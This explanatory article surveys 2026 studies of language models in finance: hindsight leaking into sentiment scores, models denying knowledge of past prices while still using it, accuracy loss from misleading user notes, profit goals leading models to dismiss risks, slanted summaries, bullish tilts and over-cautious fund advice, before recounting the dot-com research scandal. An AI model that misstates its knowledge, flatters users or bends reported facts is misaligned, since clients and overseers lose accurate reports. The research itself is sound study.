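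They also ran the prompts on GPT-5, which produces a written reasoning trace before its answer. One case was First Republic, an American bank that held an earnings call on 24 April 2023 and failed on 1 May. They asked for a sentiment score for the month ending 28 April. In the goal-blind run, the trace included a discussion of the managers' claims that the bank was stabilising, and the score was 0.3. In the goal-aware run, the trace included a reference to the bank's "failure on May 1, 2023", and the score was −0.55.

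This is only one example, and a sceptical analyst could have given a negative score without hindsight, since the managers had also reported large deposit outflows and plans to cut 20–25% of the workforce. But no one could have learned the date of the failure from the call.

### Hints and warnings

The purpose could still reach the model without the sentence about returns. In another version, the researchers began the goal-blind prompt with a short exchange in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns and the model answered cautiously. Nothing connected this exchange to the scoring task.

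Another version of the goal-aware prompt added a warning intended to correct it. The warning told the model to choose an initial score, look for places where that score relied on knowledge of the company's later performance, and penalise the score for each one. The table shows how strongly each version's departure from the goal-blind score predicted returns. A figure of 0.68 means a company ranked ten percentile points higher than under the goal-blind prompt earned about 0.07 percentage points more that month.

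| Change to the goal-blind prompt | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | 0.682 | 0.000 |
| Purpose hinted at in an earlier exchange | 0.709 | 0.096 |
| Purpose stated, with a warning against hindsight | 0.373 | −0.015 |

The hint had about the same effect as the explicit statement. The warning reduced the effect by about 45%, and the remaining effect was significant only at the 10% level. The difference between the two periods was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that hindsight persisted despite the warning is fairly weak. The warning was also a poor test of whether a model can set hindsight aside, because its first step was to give the score that "best predicts returns". A plain instruction to ignore later events might have worked better or worse.

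A more direct test suggests that such instructions mainly change how a model describes its knowledge. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models about past share prices, economic statistics and interest rate decisions, and had them state whether they already knew each answer. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if on a date before the outcome, the share of answers it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. Guessing would give about 27%. For example, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct figure, $55.51, from four options as its prediction.

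### Why this is not p-hacking, and who is responsible

Finance researchers often see results that look good on old data and fail on new data. They usually suspect p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many versions of an analysis and reports the ones that reach statistical significance. If someone tests 20 useless signals at the 5% level, at least one will probably pass by luck. Journals can respond by asking researchers to register their plans in advance or by setting a stricter threshold when there are many tests.

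Neither remedy would catch the effect in the earnings calls. A researcher could register one goal-aware prompt, run it once and report the result honestly, and the result would still be inflated. The distortion occurs while the model produces the score, before there are results to select from. A bank's validation team could therefore confirm that nobody had searched for a flattering specification and still approve a score that would not work in practice.

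Cao and colleagues place the responsibility on the user, because the model, the transcript and the scoring task stayed the same and only the disclosure changed. The people who design the workflow decide what to tell the model about the purpose of its scores, and they can test those scores on data from after the cutoff. Holding the user responsible also seems right when a professional signs an opinion, because the professional's own team wrote the disclosure.

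But developers may still be responsible. The researchers attribute the effect to how companies train models to be helpful, and users cannot change that training or inspect what the model has stored. In the hint experiment, an innocent question earlier in the conversation was enough to produce the effect. A user who writes a neutral prompt in an assistant that remembers previous chats may therefore not know which purposes it has already picked up.

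### What applies to a new opinion

The disclosed goal in this experiment was successful prediction, not a favourable answer. Disclosing it could raise or lower a score, and First Republic's fell. The experiment therefore does not show that a model will praise a borrower because a loan officer wants an approval, which is closer to the kind of request Allen and Peterson tested.

Part of the effect also depends on the model remembering market history. When a bank asks about a loan it may grant next week, the model can't recall the outcome because it hasn't happened yet. A zero in the table's last column means that any changes in the scores after the cutoff had no relation to returns. Disclosing the purpose may still have moved individual scores without making them more accurate, which wouldn't help anyone relying on them.

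GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 are old by late-2026 standards, but newer models also store a great deal of financial history. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked models for companies' quarterly earnings per share without giving them any documents. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, was close to the reported figure 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of the time for results published after the decline.

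Whether models use this memory seems to depend on the task. When four newer models ranked American shares and funds by expected return, their performance relative to an older model fell significantly after their knowledge cutoffs. There was no clear fall for Chinese assets. Earnings forecasts made from documents available at the time also showed no clear fall, even when the prompt told the models to do whatever it took to be accurate.

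*What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a reassuring result from the investment firm RA Capital's own system. It compared ratings of the same texts by recent models and by one trained before 2020. The recent models were only negligibly better at predicting returns over one and three months, and their advantage did not shrink after their training cutoffs. The twelve-month results were inconclusive. The sample included only healthcare companies that survived until 2026, and models may store less about smaller healthcare firms than about companies in the S&P 500.

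Anyone repeating the experiment would also need a reliable cutoff date. OpenAI gives a cutoff of February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Li and colleagues found that its knowledge did not fall to its lower level until June. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, propose a method that doesn't depend on a single date. They estimate how likely each prompt is to have appeared in the training data and check whether forecasts are more accurate where that likelihood is higher.

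### When the stated goal favours one answer

Two later experiments used goals that made one conclusion more convenient. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight models internal company documents with an ambiguous warning sign. In one case, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board. Some prompts added that the model's main objective was to maximise profitability, along with a reminder not to miss material risks.

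The profit objective increased the share of responses that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share recommending that the matter go to the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models also rated the same risks as less severe, so a manager who sorted the cases by severity would still have missed the risks that the models had failed to flag. The effects varied widely, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model were almost unaffected.

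A smaller repeat with four models covered other industries. The share of responses dismissing the risk rose by 20 points in cases about merger advice and by 10 points in investment management, though the second result could be due to chance. It is less certain that profit was the cause, because in another follow-up, objectives such as "sound business judgment" had effects of similar size, while an objective that mentioned only safety had almost none. Ordinary business language may be enough to make some models more tolerant of risk.

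The other experiment explains why a reader might not notice. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4, three favourable and three adverse facts about a product or decision. The models wrote one summary under a neutral instruction and another for an institution that wanted, for example, more people to invest. The summaries for the institution still included over 98% of the adverse facts, but favourable facts tended to appear earlier, and all 12 models used wording that suited the institution better (writing "just" before a cost would be an example). Finance was among the most affected of the eight subject areas.

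### Cues with no bearing on the decision

A recommendation can also change when the prompt contains no goal. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models choose repeatedly between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3. A good stock paid $10 three-quarters of the time and lost $10 otherwise, while a bad stock had those odds reversed. The models were not told whether the stock was good or bad, but they saw its result after each choice.

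The best choice follows from the probability *p* that the stock is good. A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5, so the expected payoff is:

5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 5

This exceeds the bond's $3 only when *p* is above 80%. If *p* starts at 50%, one $10 gain raises it to 75%, so the bond is still better. A second gain raises it to 90%, and a model that maximizes expected payoff should then switch to the stock.

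Before each choice, each model received a picture and described similar events the picture brought to mind. The instructions stated that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Even so, models chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. Their stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the correct values.

A bank that checked only a model's estimated default probabilities could therefore miss a shift in its recommendations. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, however, both the estimate and the choice moved. The models had also written cheerful or gloomy descriptions into the conversation, and the tone of those descriptions accounted for most of the effect. The GPT-5 series was less affected than older models.

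In a 2026 working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues found that large, advanced models often answered questions about beliefs rationally, but their answers to questions about preferences became more human-like as the models improved. Prompting the models to decide rationally reduced their biases. Better probability estimates may therefore not lead to better recommendations, because a recommendation also depends on how much risk the model treats as acceptable.

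Presenting the same fact in different words can have a similar effect. Schmitt (2026) reports in *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* that researchers at Auburn University and the University of Tulsa asked 48 models 25 investment questions, each in a neutral and a biased form. In one question, a bond had either a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or a 10% chance of losing it, depending on the version. The models were much more likely to recommend an investment when the wording was positive.

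Mentioning that a share's price was $50 a year earlier also influenced the models' valuations, although they already had the information needed to value it. Newer models were less prone to both effects but showed stronger loss aversion. So a bank that upgrades its model may get recommendations that change less when a question is reworded but lean further towards refusing risky loans.

### Models that only prepare the inputs

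In the earnings call experiment, telling the model what its score was for affected the score before anyone used it, even though the model had no part in the forecast. The experiment tested an arrangement that many firms would say protects them, in which a person makes the decision and the model only prepares the material.

Suppose a bank asks a model to rate a borrower's management, its competitive position and the outlook for its industry. An analyst enters the ratings in a scorecard, and the credit committee, seeing that all three are good, may treat them as three separate reasons to lend. If the bank told the model that the ratings were for a memo supporting approval, that one cue could have raised all three, and the committee would be counting it three times.

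If the bank tests the ratings on large companies that borrowed in 2022, the model's training data may show which ones later got into trouble, and the ratings will look better than they are. Loans made after the training data ends give a fairer test. The training data may contain less about small private borrowers, but a stated goal can still affect how the model rates them.

Goal-blind prompting can help with narrow tasks if the bank keeps the purpose out of earlier messages, attached files and the assistant's memory. It is harder to use for a summary, because the model needs to know what the reader is deciding in order to choose what to include. A lender, for example, cares more about whether the borrower can repay than about how fast its profits might grow. The bank can tell the model that the reader is considering a loan without mentioning that the relationship manager hopes to make it.

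## Client preferences and financial agents: tests with different results

A bank can keep the relationship manager's hopes out of a prompt, but the assistant may already have information about its user. Financial assistants often store users' past ratings, preferred methods and instructions. Some of this information should affect the answer, since a client who needs cash next year should get different advice from one who doesn't. It does harm when it changes what the assistant reports as fact, such as a company's growth rate. Two experiments from April 2026 suggest opposite conclusions about how models respond to what a user wants, even though both included Claude Sonnet 4.5.

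### Notes about the user

In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues at Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, tested eight models on two sets of questions about company accounts. In FinanceBench, the model receives the relevant filings and has to find or calculate a figure. In Finance Agent, it first has to find the documents with search and other tools.

The researchers applied pressure in three ways. In a rebuttal, the user told the model its answer was wrong and asked it to try again, whether or not the answer was correct. In a contradiction, the user also proposed a specific incorrect answer. In the third version, the user raised no objection, but the prompt included a note about the user's beliefs, habits or past work that conflicted with the correct answer. An example would be a note that the user is an experienced analyst who has rated the company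 a strong sell for three quarters in a row.

GPT-5.2's accuracy on FinanceBench did not fall after open disagreement. It was 0.87 at the start, 0.91 after a rebuttal and 0.87 after a contradiction. A rebuttal can raise accuracy because it gives the model a second attempt at the questions it got wrong. But its accuracy was 0.49 when the prompt included a note about the user. The table gives the results for all eight models, including their results with a filter meant to remove the notes.

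| Model | FinanceBench: no note | With note | With note and filter | Finance Agent: no note | With note | With note and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
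| GLM-4.7 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Zhao and colleagues report some of these results twice, with different figures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on FinanceBench, accuracy with the note is 0.62 in their summary and 0.45 in their detailed results. The summary lists 0.45 as Sonnet's score after a contradiction, so it may have two entries swapped. On Finance Agent, the summary gives 0.12 for both Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, while the detailed results give 0.20 and 0.06, respectively. The table above follows the detailed results, which also cover the filter.

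Zhao and colleagues conclude that notes about the user do much more harm than open disagreement. This is true on FinanceBench, where average accuracy across the eight models was about 0.84 without pressure, 0.71 after open disagreement and 0.38 with a note. The difference was much smaller on Finance Agent, where the averages were about 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. On that test, open disagreement reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.44, while the note had no effect.

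The researchers also tried harmless notes, such as one about a user who reads reports in dark mode. These barely changed the average on FinanceBench. But on Finance Agent, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 0.47 to 0.34 with a harmless note, so bias towards the user can't explain all of its fall to 0.06.

A wrong answer does less damage if the reader can see what influenced it. Zhao and colleagues had another language model judge whether each response acknowledged the effect of the note. On FinanceBench, between 23% and 49% of responses acknowledged it, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 answered wrongly 51% of the time, and 76% of those wrong answers contained no acknowledgement, so about 39% of all its answers were wrong with no sign of the cause. When the notes came from a memory tool on Finance Agent, GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models acknowledged them in at most 2% of responses.

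### When the model should follow the note

Some of these may not be actual errors. One sample note describes how the user's team calculates Amazon's days payable outstanding, a measure of how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. The team multiplies the year-end debt to suppliers by 360 and divides by the cost of sales, without averaging the debt over the year or adjusting for changes in inventory.

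Suppose a company owed its suppliers 80 at the start of the year and 100 at the end, its cost of sales was 500, and its inventory grew by 20. The team's formula gives 360 × 100 / 500, or 72 days. A formula that uses the average amount owed, a 365-day year, and cost of sales plus inventory growth gives 365 × 90 / 520, or about 63 days. Analysts could defend either figure. If the question doesn't specify a formula, an assistant can use its team's, as a sensible junior analyst would, as long as it states which one it used.

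Another sample note, about revenue growth at the software company Palantir, is much closer to a threat. It mentions a supposed adjustment to the figures, but also says that the analyst has reported AI assistants for calculating growth above 18% a year and can reject AI tools for the whole team. No assistant should change a growth rate for that reason. Because Zhao and colleagues combine both kinds of note in one accuracy score, their results overstate how often the models improperly followed the notes, though it is hard to know by how much.

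The notes were also written to mislead. A language model that had seen the correct answer wrote each one, with instructions to lead the assistant away from that answer while staying realistic. Real client files contain many preferences that have nothing to do with the question. The experiment shows how much damage a misleading note can do, but not how often ordinary files contain one.

### Filters and reliability scores

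The filter was a separate language model that read the context first and removed anything likely to bias the answer. It recovered an average of about 59% of the lost accuracy on FinanceBench and 51% on Finance Agent across the eight models. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest of the loss to the filtering model's limited ability and to technical content that made the notes hard to identify.

In another test, the notes stayed in place with a reliability score of 0.05 out of 1, while the company documents had a score of 0.95. On FinanceBench, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.83, a better result than with the filter. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.49 to 0.65, but GPT-5 Nano did not improve. Training a smaller open model on examples with misleading notes raised its accuracy with a note only from 0.36 to 0.38.

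Both methods require someone to decide which preferences are illegitimate. A filter that removes the Palantir analyst's threat may also remove the Amazon team's formula, and the team would then get figures that don't match its earlier reports. A firm that uses a filter as part of its controls would need to keep its approved methods where the filter won't remove them, separate from what users believe or want.

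### Enthusiastic investors and fraudulent funds

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested a more open kind of pressure. Powdthavee preregistered the prediction that models would weaken their fraud warnings when an investor was already enthusiastic. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, gave advice on twelve investments: three ordinary regulated funds, three risky but legitimate investments, and six schemes that no adviser should recommend. The most blatant scheme promised 40% a year with almost no volatility. A subtler one had returned 12% a year for nine years without a loss, like the fund run by the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

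The investor asked for an honest assessment in half of the conversations and admitted to being fairly keen already in the other half. In every conversation, the investor then added pressure in two more messages, for example by mentioning a friend who was happy with a similar investment. Twenty runs of each combination gave 3,360 conversations, and GPT-4o rated the strength of each warning from 0 to 5.

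Investors' enthusiasm did not weaken the models' first warnings about the six schemes, which averaged 4.64 for keen investors and 4.57 for neutral ones. Models that had declined to endorse an investment reversed that position in only 9 of 3,350 cases. Powdthavee also asked 1,201 American adults to advise on the same investments, and they were far more willing than the models to endorse the bad ones.

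| Type of investment | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulated funds | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Risky but legitimate | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent or highly suspicious | 13–14% | 0% |

The top row shows that part of the models' good record came from general caution. They did not recommend ordinary index and bond funds more than half the time, and the same caution would make them less likely to endorse a fraud. The comparison also does not show that models are better than professional advisers, because the human participants were members of the public recruited online, though most scored well on a test of financial knowledge.

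The figures also depend on the scorer. After the second message, 16% to 26% of people said they had stopped warning the investor, compared with 0% to 8% of model responses. When GPT-4o scored the written advice from people who faced keen investors, it put the figure at only 4% to 12%. Powdthavee later had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore 250 model responses in a sample with extra borderline cases. The two judges agreed every time on whether a response contained a warning, but Claude counted 20% of the responses as endorsements and GPT-4o counted 3.2%. The evidence that models warn about frauds is therefore stronger than the evidence that they never endorse them.

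The models also varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points after a single message of pressure, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. In another test with four of the models, a system prompt designed to maximise user satisfaction reduced the strength of warnings by 0.44 points, although every response still contained a warning. A firm that configures its assistant to keep clients happy may therefore get warnings that are easier to ignore.

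### Why the results differ

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the strongest warnings in Powdthavee's experiment, averaging 4.87 out of 5 on the six schemes. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a note about the user cut the same model's accuracy on FinanceBench by nearly half. The results must therefore differ mostly because of what the researchers asked for, the kind of pressure they applied and how they scored the answers.

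Powdthavee suggests that developers train models to put avoiding harm ahead of pleasing the user, and that an obvious fraud, such as a fund that promises 40% a year without risk, triggers this training. A choice between 63 and 72 days payable does not look dangerous. In the T-shirt pricing test, Claude likewise resisted a price below cost more firmly than an inflated one. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) takes a related approach, measuring how a model's conformity varies with its uncertainty.

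Powdthavee's data offer only limited support for this explanation. If warnings hold up better when a fraud is obvious, pressure should have weakened them most for the least obvious frauds, and on average it did not. But warnings about the subtlest schemes disappeared entirely in 6% to 8% of cases, compared with under 2% for the more obvious ones. The comparison also covers only a small part of the range between a clear danger and an open question, because an adviser should have refused to endorse any of the six schemes.

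The kind of pressure may matter too. "I'm really excited about this" is easy to recognise as enthusiasm, but a stored note that an analyst's team calculates growth in a certain way reads like part of the job. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier conversation, and that extracting memories accounted for much of the increase. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked user profiles to more agreement, though not in every model.

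But storage alone can't explain what Zhao and colleagues found. On FinanceBench, average accuracy was 0.38 when the note was in the prompt and 0.51 when it came from a memory tool. GPT-5.2 scored 0.49 with the same kind of note in the prompt and 0.79 with the memory tool. The note's content probably matters more than where the firm keeps it. Many of the notes gave an alternative answer and a professional reason for it, which Powdthavee's enthusiastic investors could not do.

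A fact about the user can also affect a recommendation without supplying an alternative answer. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites an experiment in which models advised an executive on investment spending. They recommended cuts more often when the executive's bonus depended on current earnings. Whether to cut investment is a matter of judgment, so no safety rule prevented the models from recommending cuts.

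Finally, the two experiments measured different things. In Powdthavee's experiment, a model could soften its language considerably and still count as having warned the investor, whereas FinanceBench answers were either right or wrong. A fairer comparison would swap the pressures, so that an enthusiastic investor asks for Palantir's growth rate and a stored note describes an analyst who has always liked the fraudulent fund. Neither experiment did this, so a bank should not yet take a model's warnings about frauds as evidence that it will keep a debt ratio or a profit forecast unchanged under pressure, which is closer to what Zhao and colleagues tested.

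### A tilt towards buying

The bias described so far follows what the user believes or wants, but a model can also lean towards one conclusion regardless of who is asking. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, looked for this second kind of bias using posts from r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where private investors argue for or against particular shares. They took 15,206 detailed posts from 2013 to 2022 that had received human replies, and used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small conversational model, to write new replies to them.

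The measure of tone was the probability that a language model, given the text, assigned to a rise in the share price. The posts on their own averaged 0.63. With human replies the average was 0.40, and with AI replies it was about 0.66. Most of the 0.26 gap between human and AI replies therefore arose because people raised objections that were absent from the AI replies.

The model's replies to bearish posts, which predict a fall in the price, were more optimistic than the human replies, by 0.10 or 0.13 depending on which model measured the tone. If the model simply agreed with users more than people did, its replies should have been more pessimistic. Balasubramaniam and colleagues conclude that the model has a bullish default, meaning that it tends to predict a rise before taking the user's view into account.

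Agreement probably still plays a part. On the measure that gave 0.13 for bearish posts, the gap for all posts was twice as large. In a check with GPT-4o-mini on 2,000 posts, the gap was 0.56 for bullish posts and 0.17 for bearish ones. A simplified version of the researchers' formula combines the two influences:

Reply = (1 − *τ*) × default + *τ* × user's view

Here *τ* is the weight the model gives to the user, from 0 to 1. Suppose the default is 0.8 and *τ* is 0.5. A bearish user with a view of 0.3 gets a reply of 0.55, and a bullish user with a view of 0.7 gets 0.75. The two users' views average 0.5, but the replies average 0.65.

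Paired-prompt tests present the same evidence with favourable and unfavourable requests. In the example, such a test would detect the difference of 0.20 between the two replies, but not the default, which raises both. To detect the default, a tester needs cases with a known right answer or evenly balanced evidence.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equal numbers of buy and sell arguments for each of 427 large American companies. The predicted gain or loss was the same size in every argument, and the models had to choose between buying and selling. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 chose to buy technology shares about 96% of the time. GPT-4.1 was much closer to even and leaned slightly towards selling in seven of eleven sectors. All the companies had stayed in the S&P 500 for five years, so the preference for buying may partly reflect what the models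 had learned about successful firms.

Training for conversation seems to increase the bullish tilt in the Reddit experiment. Balasubramaniam and colleagues repeated it with the base version of the Mistral model, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. By one measure, its replies were 0.02 more bullish than the human ones, compared with 0.11 for the conversational version. Telling the conversational version that it was a professional investor closed only about 14% of its gap with the human replies on the main measure. The forum users' replies are not a standard of accuracy, so these results don't prove that the AI replies were too optimistic.

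### Portfolios that depend on one answer

Advice to private clients can also go wrong by giving one of the client's own statements too much weight. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) call it "heuristic collapse" when a decision that should depend on many factors comes to depend on one or two. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, investment horizon and stated risk tolerance varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, such as index funds, bonds and savings accounts.

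To see which details drove the portfolios, the researchers trained simpler statistical models to predict each allocation from the client's profile, then calculated how much of the predictive weight each detail had. For the amount in shares, stated risk tolerance had 88% of the weight with GPT-4o and between 54% and 69% with the three GPT-5.4 models.

They summarise this with a concentration score, which adds up the squares of all the shares of weight:

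Concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

The score is the sum of the squared weights, so it would be 0.10 (10 × 0.1²) if ten details had equal weight and 1 if one detail had all the weight. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares. Risk tolerance, with a weight of 0.88, contributed about 0.77 (0.88²) of that.

Ross and Lo object that risk tolerance measures only a client's willingness to take risks. Suitability rules also require an adviser to consider the client's capacity to bear losses. Two clients might both describe themselves as aggressive investors, though one is 35 and has large savings, while the other is 70, has debts and will need the money in three years. An adviser who gave them similar portfolios would neglect the second client, even though the advice matched what that client asked for.

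Ross and Lo cite a study of 32 models by Fieberg and colleagues, who found the same dependence on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate under standard portfolio theory. Some of the other patterns are also sensible. For example, the amount in tax-advantaged accounts depended mainly on whether the client was saving for education. The weights show only which details best predict a portfolio, so a detail with a small weight could still make an important difference to a few clients.

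Web search helped unevenly. When GPT-4o had to search for current market information, risk tolerance's share of the weight for cash and savings fell from 82% to 42%, but its share for stocks fell only from 88% to 81%. With GPT-5.4 Mini, its share for stocks rose. Searching also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients, perhaps because every search led to the same popular products.

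Advisers can affect this answer too. An adviser who wants to sell a share fund could record a cautious client as "moderately aggressive", and the client's debts may do little to offset that entry. The written explanation could still mention the client's age, income and family, so the advice would look personal.

### What people do with slanted advice

A slanted answer causes harm only if someone acts on it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied whether people do, using 1,510 American participants and 30 tasks, such as dividing money between a savings account and a fund, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating a tax bill. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then decided either directly or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

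The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 standard deviations between the groups without the chatbot. In a separate survey, 82% of 249 researchers predicted that such advice would push the groups further apart. The effect did not differ significantly between financial and other tasks, and participants' answers also became more accurate where a correct answer existed.

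Sycophancy still mattered, because the groups no longer moved closer together when the researchers told the chatbot to help participants feel confident about their leaning. But they did not move further apart than people who had no chatbot. Participants rated this version slightly less useful, which gives developers little reason to build it.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, all of which favoured the user's side. On average, they did so about as strongly as Conlon and Schwardmann's own chatbot, with no significant trend since 2024. Other tests may give different results, since *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* cites recent benchmarks in which the newest models were less sycophantic.

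The experiment is a limited guide to financial advice because the bonuses were a few dollars at most, and people may react differently when their savings or reputation are involved. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found harm in personal conflicts, where a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this study compared a sycophantic chatbot with one designed to avoid sycophancy, and had no group without AI advice.

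Conlon and Schwardmann think people benefited because the chatbot still gave them useful information and because they allowed for its flattery. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, which fits this account. Someone who knows that a chatbot usually offers six supporting arguments out of ten can treat six as neutral and eight as a good sign.

A credit committee can't make the same adjustment when it reads a loan memo, because it doesn't know what the loan officer told the model. Suppose the memo gives six reasons to lend and four to refuse. If the officer wanted to approve the loan, that is the usual slant and tells the committee very little. If the officer was sceptical, the memo goes against the officer's view and is good evidence in the borrower's favour.

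## Wall Street research: independence rules after the dot-com scandal

Investors who read analysts' reports during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s were in much the same position as that credit committee. They saw a share's rating, but not the e-mails in which the analyst's colleagues had discussed what it should be. American regulators later obtained those e-mails and wrote rules to stop investment bankers from influencing analysts' conclusions. They wrote the rules for human analysts, who have salaries, managers and opinions of their own. A bank that drafts its research with a language model has to work out which rules still protect readers.

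### How bankers obtained favourable ratings

Companies pay investment banks large fees to manage public share sales, and they prefer banks whose analysts will recommend the shares. In April 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Henry Blodget, whose team at Merrill Lynch had covered internet companies. According to the SEC's *Complaint*, the firm paid for research partly out of banking revenue and expected Blodget's team to help bankers win business. He described one week's schedule in March 1999 as 85% banking and 15% research. In November 2000, managers asked analysts to list their contributions to banking, which counted towards their pay. Blodget listed over 52 completed or potential deals and estimated that the deals his team had worked on over the past year produced about $115 million in revenue.

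Merrill Lynch rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), with one number for the next 12 months and another for the longer term. Blodget never gave an internet share a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. A junior colleague told a banking client that the team didn't cover anything rated worse than 3, so 3 ("neutral") was in practice the lowest rating.

The e-mails about GoTo.com, an internet advertising company, show how one rating came about. In September 2000, Merrill Lynch won the job of raising money for GoTo's European subsidiary and began research on GoTo in connection with that job. In November, Blodget asked a junior analyst for an honest opinion. The analyst saw no reason to own the share, thought it could fall further, and worried that ordinary clients were losing their retirement savings because the team didn't want to anger GoTo's finance chief.

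In January 2001, research managers favoured rating GoTo 3-2, meaning neutral for a year and a moderate gain after that. A banker replied that the plan had been to start with a 3-1 once the share price reached $10, and that nobody wanted to see a 3-2. The price passed $10 the following week, and Blodget published a 3-1 on 11 January. He answered "nothin" that day when a client asked what was interesting about GoTo "except banking fees".

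A reader would have struggled to find anything wrong with the report. The "neutral" half of the rating was close to what the analysts believed, and the report disclosed that online advertising was weak. The bankers' version differed from the managers' by one grade in the long-term half of the rating, where "accumulate" meant a gain of 10–20% and "buy" meant more than 20%. An analyst could have defended either grade, as with a choice between two discount rates. The SEC called the report fraudulent because the analysts had privately expressed contrary views and left them out.

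The bankers' interests could also push a rating down. On 22 and 23 May 2001, Merrill Lynch recommended GoTo as attractive. On 25 May, GoTo's managers told a banker that they were leaning towards another firm for their next share sale. Later that day an analyst drafted a downgrade, arguing that the shares had become expensive, although their price had fallen slightly since the recommendations. Blodget approved it with an obscenity about the company and published it on 6 June, the morning GoTo announced underwriters that did not include Merrill Lynch.

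Merrill Lynch's manual already barred staff from telling bankers or the company being rated about a planned rating, with exceptions that didn't apply here. But the firm also rewarded analysts for helping the bankers, and staff didn't follow the policy. Merrill Lynch settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Blodget agreed to pay $4 million and never again to work for a broker, dealer or investment adviser, as the SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003) records.

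### The Global Research Analyst Settlement

Both cases were part of the Global Research Analyst Settlement, in which twelve investment banks settled allegations that their bankers had improperly influenced research. The first ten settled in April 2003, and the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) lists the terms. Deutsche Bank Securities and Thomas Weisel Partners followed in August 2004. *Deutsche Bank Securities Inc. and Thomas Weisel Partners LLC Settle Enforcement Actions* (2004), from NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, lists what they paid.

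| Payment, in millions of dollars | First ten firms | Last two firms | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 487.5 | 37.5 | 525.0 |
| Disgorgement (surrender of improper gains) | 387.5 | 30.0 | 417.5 |
| Independent research for clients | 432.5 | 27.5 | 460.0 |
| Investor education | 80.0 | 5.0 | 85.0 |
| Total | 1,387.5 | 100.0 | 1,487.5 |

Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, paid the most, $400 million. The penalties include $100 million that Merrill Lynch had already paid to the states and $7.5 million that Deutsche Bank paid for producing its e-mails late. By April 2003, Deutsche Bank had handed over less than a quarter of the relevant e-mails, which delayed the investigation of the bank by more than a year. Regulators needed such e-mails because they couldn't tell from a published rating whether its author disagreed with it.

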